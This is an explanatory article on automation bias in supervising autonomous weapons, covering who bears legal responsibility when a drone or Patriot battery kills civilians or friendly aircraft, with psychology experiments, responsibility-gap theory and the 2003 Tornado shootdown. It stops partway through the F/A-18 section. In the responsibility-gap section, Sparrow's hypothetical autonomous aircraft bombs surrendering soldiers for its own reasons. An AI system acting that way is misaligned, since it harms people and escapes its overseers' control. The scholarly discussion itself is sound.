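# Automation bias and legal responsibility when a weapon's human supervisor did not monitor it

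## What the supervisor of a weapon is meant to do, and the kinds of responsibility

Many modern weapons find or identify targets by computer. Armed forces usually give such a weapon a human supervisor, whose job is to notice when the machine is wrong and to stop it. If the supervisor does not notice and civilians die, responsibility may fall on the supervisor, a commander, the people who designed or bought the weapon, or the state that used it. Who is responsible depends partly on psychology, because people tend to watch a reliable machine less closely, and partly on law, under which the degree of blame depends on what a person knew or ought to have known.

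*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) uses a hypothetical case, slightly altered from one by the legal scholar McFarland, to work out when the operator of an armed drone commits a war crime. The drone patrols a road in a war zone, and its software labels a vehicle as an enemy military truck. In one version, the drone sends the operator a request to fire, and the operator approves it. In the other, the drone starts its attack immediately, and the operator does not press the button that would stop it. The vehicle is actually a civilian car, and live video on the operator's screen shows suitcases strapped to its roof.

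### In the loop and on the loop

An operator is "in the loop" if the drone has to wait for their approval before it attacks, and "on the loop" if they can only stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy on these weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The drone that attacks without requesting approval fits this definition, and its stop button places it in the "operator-supervised" subtype. The drone that must request approval is closer to what the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches the two sets of terms in roughly this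 way, but cautions that "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for people to decide on, and it need not control any weapon. The US military's Maven Smart System is an example. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that US units used it to do, with twenty people, work that had required a targeting cell with more than two thousand support staff in the Iraq war. Staff reductions on that scale leave far fewer people to notice an error.

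The same weapon can sometimes run with its operator either in the loop or on the loop. The arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which would put that operator in the loop. According to Just Security, the choice to let a weapon act alone matters as much as its technical ability to do so.

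American policy leaves that choice fairly open. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that officials and commentators often cite a rule requiring a human in the loop when no such rule exists. The directive calls for designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and for operators to act with "appropriate care". In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes a planned move from humans who initiate actions to systems where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring".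 If that happens, more operators will be in the position of the one with the stop button.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even when contrary information is available. An operator shows this bias by accepting the label "military truck" despite seeing the suitcases on the video. Automation complacency is watching a machine less carefully than one should because one assumes it is working correctly, as when an operator never looks at the video because the drone has been right all month. The two overlap a good deal in practice, and Coco treats both as forms of overtrust. People can also make the opposite error of rejecting a machine's correct output in favour of their own judgment, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

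Overtrust produces two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on the machine's wrong advice, as when the operator approves the strike on the car. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Suppose the truck really had been military, but the software did not detect a family standing beside it. An operator who looked no further because no alert appeared would have made an error of omission. Lawyers use "omission" more widely, for any failure to act, so not pressing the stop button is an omission in law even when the screen displayed a wrong label.

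People are more likely to overtrust a machine that is consistently accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. After a long run of correct answers, an operator has little reason to check the machine and little practice at checking it. People also overtrust more when they have to do other tasks by hand while monitoring, or monitor several machines at once. Coco adds that people defer more to a machine the less they have to do themselves, so leaving a person only one click to make may not keep a weapon safe.

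In combat, operators are also under stress and have little time to decide. The crew of a Patriot missile battery that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 had about a minute. In a steep hierarchy, a junior operator who knows how much the armed forces have spent on a system may hesitate to contradict it. Relying on the machine's assessment can also make a lethal decision feel more reasonable than it was. Most of the evidence for all this comes from civilian settings such as aviation, and the experiments vary more than a short list of conditions suggests.

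### Three ways in which oversight fails

Formal oversight is the checking that rules and job descriptions assign to a person, while actual oversight is the checking that the person did and was able to do. After a bad strike, an armed force can nearly always point to formal oversight. Actual oversight may have fallen short in any of three ways, and the differences between them are very important.

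*The person could have checked and did not.* The video was clear, and the operator had five minutes to spare and the training and authority to call off the attack, but was looking at a phone. Here suspicion falls on the operator, though others may share the blame, such as a superior who knew about the phone.

*The person could not have checked.* *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) says a person cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do, or one that works too fast or handles too many variables to control in real time. A drone that gives its operator two seconds and no video fits both descriptions, as does software whose reasoning no operator could follow even in an hour. Blaming the operator in these cases makes little sense. It makes more sense to question the people who designed the weapon, those who approved it for use, and the commander who put one operator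 in charge of twelve drones. The Department of Defense gives such people duties of their own. The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, the system must give clear feedback on its status, and the armed services must set up the training.

*The organisation told the person not to check.* A standing order might tell operators to approve every target that the software scores above a certain confidence level. Kahn and colleagues generally trace overtrust to human error, but make an exception for procedures that tell operators to carry out the machine's recommendations without critical thinking. The failure then lies with whoever wrote and approved the order. The order does not automatically clear the operator, though, and someone who saw the suitcases and approved the strike anyway is in a different position from someone who obeyed the order with the video switched off.

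Real cases will often combine these failures. An officer who assigns twelve drones to one operator may have much the same effect as one who forbids the operator to check. To tell the failures apart, investigators need the drone's logs and the operator's screen recordings, which show what the operator did, and the staffing tables, training records and written orders, which show what the operator was able and allowed to do. They need both sets of evidence because an inquiry that examines only the operator's conduct will tend to find only operator error.

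### The ladder of fault

Criminal law mostly grades blame by state of mind. Legal systems draw the lines in somewhat different places, but the levels are roughly as follows, from most to least blameworthy.

| Rung | State of mind | The drone's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Meaning to cause the harm | Recognises a civilian car and lets the attack run in order to kill the people inside |
| Knowledge | Being aware of the relevant fact, or that the harm will follow in the ordinary course of events | Recognises a civilian car and lets the attack run because stopping it would reveal the drone's position |
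| Recklessness | Being aware of a serious risk and going ahead without justification | Sees the suitcases, suspects that the label is wrong, approves anyway |
| Negligence | Failing to notice an unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed | Has time to look at the video and never does |
| Blameless mistake | Holding a false belief that a reasonable person would have shared | Studies the video, which is too blurred to show the suitcases |

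Definitions differ most visibly for negligence. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. English law, as Coco presents it, requires only that the person fell below the standard of a reasonable person by taking an unjustifiable risk.

A mistake of fact is a false belief about the facts, and it can defeat a charge that requires knowledge or intent. The belief must be honest, but it need not be reasonable. An operator who sincerely mistook the car for a truck did not know that it was civilian, however careless the error, though a court may find it hard to believe that a very careless error was sincere. A careless mistake does not defeat a charge of negligence, because that charge alleges carelessness.

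An operator who had some doubt and fired anyway may be reckless, while one who trusted the drone too completely to doubt it is at most negligent. Oddly, then, stronger automation bias can make an operator less culpable. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, usually requires intent and knowledge, and Coco concludes that an operator who overtrusted the weapon will usually not meet that requirement.

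### Who can answer, and in what way

Responsibility for a death can be criminal, disciplinary or civil. Criminal responsibility means that a court convicts and punishes an individual. Disciplinary responsibility allows an armed force to reprimand, demote or dismiss one of its own members for a breach of duty without proving a war crime. Civil responsibility means paying compensation, and victims may try to sue a manufacturer or a government as well as the operator.

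Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explain that a state can also, in theory, be responsible under international law when its agents breach any rule of the law of war, whereas only certain serious violations are crimes for which an individual can stand trial. They note that it is unsettled when an unintended accident counts as a breach.

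The rule closest to the supervisor's job is the duty to take feasible precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything practicable to verify that the target is military and to spare civilians. What is practicable depends on the circumstances, including the time and information available. As Bo and colleagues point out, failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime under international law. A state could therefore be in breach of this duty in the case of the car on the road even if no individual had committed a war crime.

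### The responsibility gap

Sometimes serious harm occurs and nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. Matthias called this a responsibility gap and argued that learning machines make it unavoidable. He started from a condition most people accept, that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they controlled, which means they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do. This works well enough for ordinary machines, where an operator who follows the manual is responsible for the result and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual.

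Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was, and uses this to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Such machines learn by trial and error, so some errors are part of the design, and no one had enough control over this one to be fairly blamed for it.

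Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war with the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, for its own reasons and not because of a malfunction. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame: the programmers, the commander and the machine. The programmers may have disclosed that the machine could choose wrong targets, and in any case they no longer control a system that learns, any more than parents control grown children. The commander's orders did not determine what the machine did. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not responsible enough to be punished. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

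Sparrow allows that requiring a person to approve each strike would avoid the problem for a time, but argues that the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links will push armies to drop the requirement. Even while it lasts, approval does not fully solve the problem. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon that software has marked as hostile relies on the software for the decisive fact, whether the target is hostile.

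In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, a "blank check". This partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, since the person agreed to it. It would not help a prosecutor who has to prove what that person knew.

Unlike Sparrow's aircraft, the drone on the road had no motives; it mislabelled a car. Sparrow accepts a comparison between existing weapons and long-range artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts the risk that a shell will miss and stays responsible if it does. Matthias similarly concedes that manufacturers may be at fault for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. In both concessions, responsibility attaches to a human decision made before the machine went wrong.

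The drone case can still leave a gap in criminal responsibility. The operator honestly believed the label. The commander assumed that the operator was checking. The designers had disclosed an error rate, and the officials who approved the drone had judged it acceptable. Each may have been somewhat careless without having the knowledge or intent that a war-crimes charge usually requires. This gap does not depend on the machine having a will of its own. Discipline, compensation and a claim against the state all still remain possible.

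## Experiments on how well people check a machine

An operator who never looks at the video may be unusually careless, or may be doing what most people would do in the same position. Psychologists have tried to find out which by having people supervise machines that sometimes fail and counting the errors they miss. The early work came from aviation, where pilots supervised computers long before soldiers supervised drones.

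### The flight-simulator experiments

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which eighty students flew a basic simulator, half with an automated aid and half with instruments alone. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of people doing the same job with and without a computer's help.

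Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. For half the students, the aid announced these events and told them what to do.

Each session contained 100 events. The aid gave no instruction for six of them and gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that the instruments were always right, so a student who noticed a conflict had no reason to follow the aid.

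Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or about 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events, or about 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, and only one student in the group never did so. The 41% figure is the most relevant to a supervisor who did not monitor a weapon, because it measures errors of omission by people who could see the gauges and had been told to watch them.

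Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Anyone choosing equipment by its overall score would therefore choose the aid, even though it introduces a new kind of error.

The students did not think the aid was infallible. It flagged 94% of events, and they relied on it too much even though they guessed, on average, that it had flagged only about 81%. This makes negligence harder to distinguish from recklessness, because a person can know that a machine makes mistakes in general without suspecting that it is making one now. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

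Aviation Today describes an experiment in which professional pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of a fire were available, but virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the computer's message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

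An inquiry that asks operators how they normally verify a target may therefore get honest but wrong answers. Aviation Today also suggests that some apparent faith in the computer may be self-doubt. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that the computer has detected something the pilot missed.

### Instructions, partners and accountability

Armed forces can try to remedy automation bias by ordering operators to verify, adding a second person, or putting a reminder on the screen. Skitka tested all three on 144 students, who used the same simulator either alone or in pairs. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, some were told that they must, and some were taught what errors of omission and commission are and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction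 from the aid.

None of these measures reduced errors of omission. Neither the second person nor the word on the screen made a difference to errors of commission. Students told that they must verify followed 3.31 of the six wrong instructions on average, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 followed by those told only that they could. Explaining the errors did reduce the average, to 2.59, but students still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, even though they could have checked the events with a glance.

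Another possible remedy, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested in 2000, is to make people answer for their mistakes. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, report that this study found that holding people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions can reduce automation bias in a flight simulator. This matters to the law because proposals for new offences to deter careless supervision rest on the assumption that the prospect of blame makes people check.

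Other experiments give reasons to doubt that holding people accountable makes them check a machine more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots in 1998 and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did make fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only when they went back over the data. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

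Kupfer and colleagues tested a milder form of accountability on participants who chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Telling participants that the system could make errors led them to check more, but telling them that they were responsible for the decision did not.

A reminder of responsibility is much weaker than a threat of prison, so these results do not rule out deterrence. They suggest that people check more when they know how a machine goes wrong, and that knowing who will be blamed helps much less. The pilots' results also fit the possibility that people who fail to check often do not realise it, in which case a threat can do little to stop them.

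### West Point cadets and the general public

The flight studies used students and civilian pilots, and none involved a weapon. Kahn and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct experimental test of automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, the director of a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's academy, emailed 529 cadets and offered a small amount of course credit for taking part. Of these, 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

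The public sample came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia, did the same task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. If operators follow the same pattern, a brief introductory course might leave them more trusting of AI than no course would. The finding for the most knowledgeable group is less certain than the rest, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the study's quiz questions about AI correctly.

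In both studies, participants compared the taper of an aircraft's wings, its wing tips and its tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed ones, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

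Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. They report the results with two different denominators.

| What the participant did | Out of | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | Easier trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected the AI's correct answer | Easier trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer | 45.1% | 44.4% |
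| Followed the AI's wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | Easier trials in which the AI's advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The adjusted estimates take account of age, sex, practice scores, and the participants' background in AI and beliefs about it. They are about twice as high as the figures in the top row because they leave out the trials in which the AI was right. The relevant figures for a court that wants to know how often people follow a machine when it is wrong are 18.2% and 8.3%. On either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

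The 45% figure needs more caution. The two upper rows rest on 1,592 trials for the public, which the paper describes as trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with advice from an AI about 45% of the time, would produce roughly 1,580 trials with AI advice of any kind. If the 1,592 include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, some people counted as rejecting good advice had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

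The cadets were also better at the task itself. When practising with no time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. A person who is guessing has good reason to take a machine's advice, so some of what the study counts as bias in the public may have been sensible. However, the cadets' advantage remained after adjustment for practice scores.

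Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they had heard that the adviser was extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). The public hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust among the cadets, which would be reasonable if the description had been informative, but it had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. The cadets were relying on an assurance they could not check, as operators often must when a manufacturer or test office tells them how good a weapon is. Operators who adjust their trust in response to such assurances may be more easily misled by a false one than operators who ignore them.

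Neither group changed its answers significantly more often on an AI's advice than on a human analyst's. Some of the errors may therefore reflect a general readiness to take advice, which would also affect an operator who relied on a colleague.

The cadets' results are limited evidence about soldiers at war. The cadets were volunteers answering a survey, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The public had done the task in 2022, three years earlier, and the researchers say they cannot prove that West Point's training explains the difference. They call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces, and mid- and late-career officers. Those groups are closer to the people who supervise weapons.

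The design also could not measure errors of omission, which is a more serious limitation for the question of who answers for an unwatched weapon. Participants began every round by looking at an aircraft and committing to an answer. In rounds with no recommendation, they then moved on with no chance to revise. They never had to keep watching a screen on which nothing happened, so they had no opportunity to stop watching.

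An operator on the loop may never form a first opinion, because the label "military truck" is already on the screen when they look, if they look at all. Committing to an answer first probably protects people to some extent, since it gives them something to compare with the machine's answer. The low error rate among cadets is encouraging for officers who examine a target before a computer gives its answer, but it is weak evidence of how the same officers would perform in the sixth hour of a quiet shift. The 41% error rate in the old flight simulator is still more relevant to that situation, even though the participants were undergraduates using a joystick.

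### Measuring the operator's share of a decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure how much a person contributed to the decisions they were supposed to control, which error counts do not show. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties an operator is accountable for, from causal responsibility, the operator's actual contribution to the outcome. An operator can have full role responsibility but almost no causal responsibility.

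Their measure uses entropy, which in information theory means the amount of uncertainty about something. If Z is the outcome, such as whether the weapon fires, its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of each possible outcome. An outcome that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, written H(Z | Y), is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. Douer and Meyer define the human's responsibility for the outcome as

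Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once everything the machine did is known. The model attributes that remainder to the human. A score of 0 means the machine's output completely determines the outcome, and a score of 1 means the outcome is independent of the machine.

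For a weapon that labels each object and lets an operator make the final choice, the formula simplifies to H(X | Y) / H(X), where Y is the machine's label and X is the operator's choice. If the machine recommends "engage" and "abort" equally often, and the operator overrides each at the same rate, the operator's choices are also split evenly. H(X) is then 1 bit, and the score depends only on the override rate.

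- An operator who never overrides scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation also knows the choice.
- An operator who overrides 1% of the time scores −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99, which is about 0.08.
- An operator who overrides 5% of the time scores about 0.29 by the same calculation.

Douer and Meyer also calculated the responsibility score of a perfectly rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is and has some information of their own. They measure accuracy by how far apart, in standard deviations, targets and non-targets appear to the machine or the operator. The operator's score falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as accurate as the operator on this scale, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as accurate.

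The score is low because it is rational for the operator to defer to a much better judge. An operator whose values differ greatly from the designers' would defer less. If the operator's threshold for firing differs from the machine's by more than a factor of ten, for example because the operator is far more worried about killing civilians, responsibility rises to 40–50% even when the machine is three times as good as the operator.

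The model can give an operator in the loop the same score as one on the loop, because both see the machine's label and can reject it. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model leaves out time. This omission matters a lot when a supervisor has a few seconds to find a stop button.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

People are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did. In the first of two experiments, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a computer's classification. The lengths of good and defective items overlapped, so nobody could be certain. Half of the students did an easy version of the task and half did a hard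 one, which made them less accurate. Each student worked with two systems, one more accurate than the other.

| Student | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

Most of the predictions were fairly close, except those for the less accurate students who used the accurate system. These students should have followed the system's light almost every time, but they kept giving weight to their own poor judgment of the rectangles.

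This is the opposite of what happened in the flight simulator, and differences between the tasks may explain why. The factory inspectors had up to 30 seconds, a single thing to look at, and feedback after every answer, while the student pilots had to manage a joystick and had an aid that alerted them only when something needed doing. Whether people trust a machine too much or too little seems to depend heavily on how their task is designed.

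The students also rated on a seven-point scale how far they had relied on each system and whether they could have done as well without it. Douer and Meyer found that these feelings of responsibility, like the measured values, correlated strongly with the model's predictions. People apparently have some sense of when they are contributing little. An operator who tells an inquiry that the machine was making the decisions may be right, even if this sounds like an excuse.

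### Why a causal share is not a measure of blame

A court would be wrong to treat such a score as a measure of guilt. It measures how unpredictable an operator's choices are to someone who knows the machine's output, and an operator can be unpredictable without being careful. One who ignored the screen and tossed a coin for every target would score 1, the maximum. In the worked example, an operator who overrode the 1% of recommendations that were wrong would score 0.08, and so would one who overrode 1% at random. An armed force that had to show a minimum score could reach it by telling its operators to reject an occasional strike for no reason.

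A score of 0 is just as ambiguous. An operator can get it by studying every object and finding the machine right each time, or by approving everything while looking at a phone. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends also scores 0, because the recommendation still predicts the choice perfectly.

Investigators can learn more by comparing the operator's overrides with the machine's known error rate. If the machine made 1,000 recommendations, about 50 of them wrong, and the operator overrode none, then the operator caught none of the errors. The human check was therefore not working, whatever the rules required, though the operator may not have been able to catch any of the errors.

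The score is also an average over many decisions, and it assumes that the machine, the operator and their surroundings stay much the same. It cannot measure how far an operator caused one particular death. It is probably most useful before a weapon enters service, when a low predicted score would indicate that the planned human check will add very little.

Douer and Meyer warn that keeping people in the loop when they have little real influence may expose them to unjustified legal liability. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, someone who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

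### What experiments can do in a legal case

A psychologist giving evidence about the drone that attacked a civilian car could tell the court how likely an operator was to fail to look at the video, given how the task was set up, but not whether this operator had looked at it. Such evidence may help the operator.

If volunteers who are trying to do well miss two in five of the events that a machine fails to flag, one missed event is weak evidence that an operator was less careful than a reasonable person. It is even weaker evidence of negligence under the Model Penal Code, which sets a stricter test.

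A prosecutor could fairly reply that a common failing can still be negligent, because the reasonable person is a legal standard rather than an average. A court may also expect more of a trained soldier than of an undergraduate, and the West Point results suggest that it should. The prosecutor could also point out that the pilots who shut down a healthy engine knew they should have looked for other signs of fire.

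The kind of failure also matters. According to Coco, overtrust can be conscious or unconscious, and it affects experts as well as novices. An operator whose attention drifted can reasonably cite this research in their defence, but it offers much less support to one who decided that looking was a waste of time. That operator may have come close to recklessness if they were aware of a serious risk that the label was wrong.

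The same evidence can count against the people who set up the task, because designers and commanders could have planned for an error that researchers can predict. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, so an inquiry could examine the design and the organisation as well as the operator. A defence ministry would also struggle to say that the danger was unknown. Kahn and colleagues note that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias.

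In Skitka's second experiment, students who were ordered to verify did not make significantly fewer errors than students who were not. This weakens the defence an organisation would probably offer, which is that its manual required operators to verify every target and the operator did not. If the operator also had twelve drones to watch and a few seconds for each, the order looks more like a way to assign blame in advance than a way to prevent mistakes.

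The designers could answer that their system reduced errors overall, as the aid in the flight simulator did. This is a serious argument, since a weapon that makes fewer mistakes may save lives even if its supervisors miss more of those that remain. But it does not excuse leaving out precautions that would have taken almost no effort or money. In the same simulator, students who had the typical errors explained to them followed about a third fewer wrong instructions. An armed force that knew this and still gave its operators only an order to be careful would have to justify that decision.

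## Air-defence errors: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the USS Vincennes

The US Army had a warning about overtrust eleven years before its Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls writing a 1992 paper on how people misuse automated systems, when he was a psychologist working with the Army's air-defence community. The Army did not act on it. In the opening weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot crews destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. An Army investigator later read the paper and told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened.

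The Patriot crews trusted incorrect information from their system, whereas the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 despite correct information from theirs.

### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its software classifies what the radar detects, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone halts it. In both modes the operator can abort a missile in flight.

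Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Letting a computer control those engagements was reasonable, since operators would have had little time to act and few friendly aircraft would have been at that height. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where mistaking one object for another is much easier. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly.

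When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired ballistic missiles that flew too fast for a person to take part in every step of the response. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the war that it grew complacent. It then reduced crew training and assigned less experienced people to the crews.

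### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, coming straight towards them. They sent an electronic query to find out whether the object was friendly and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado, which had just begun its descent to land, and killed both of its crew instantly.

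Published accounts leave some doubt about which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests that they were in the loop. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's operation in this war "largely automatic", and Hawley treats both shootdowns as results of the automatic mode. The mode matters legally because it determines whether the crew approved the attack or failed to stop it. It may have made little practical difference to the crew, who would have seen the same symbol and had the same minute to respond in either mode.

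A Royal Air Force board of inquiry listed eight factors that contributed to the accident, and most of them were outside the crew's control.

The software's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they drew on the many different models around the world, and a Tornado descending to land satisfied them. The board thought that the rules should have been much tighter and should have reflected the threat from Iraq in particular. The crew could hardly have corrected the rules in a minute, even if they had known about the problem.

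Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system in which a ground unit sends a signal and a friendly aircraft automatically answers with a code. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board believed that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

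The crew's query was also a weaker check than it appeared. The software already counted the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so when the crew queried the object and got no reply, this did not independently confirm that it was one.

Communications were poor because the battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link to give them a wider picture of the aircraft around them. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon chose its own targets. The board thought that a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

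The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, which focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Hawley adds that Patriot training before the war relied on rote drills, which the Army's board of inquiry later criticised.

### Why trust was a poor policy in Iraq

Trusting the software would have made more sense in a war with many enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, against about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. When friendly flights outnumber missiles by that much, even a very accurate system will give a high proportion of false warnings. If Patriot had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have given about four false warnings alongside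 the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong.

The real figures were fairly close to this. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft. An operator who had heard only that the system almost never misidentified an aircraft would not have known that its warnings were this unreliable. Someone had to work that out from the number of friendly flights, and planners at headquarters were much better placed to do it than a crew looking at one symbol.

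The Army's approach had some merit. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Crews who hesitated more might have let one through. Waiting to see whether a target was an anti-radiation missile was also dangerous, because such a missile would have killed the crew.

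However, waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The British board believed that if the crew had delayed firing, the aircraft's flight path would have changed and the software would have reclassified it. Waiting was therefore the one check that might have worked, but the crew's training had taught them not to use it. Of the three ways in which oversight fails, this was mostly the one in which people have little chance to check and their organisation discourages them from checking.

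### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to add a human check while keeping the automatic mode. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the computer could still choose a target but could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. Switching a launcher from standby to ready therefore served, in effect, as approval to fire.

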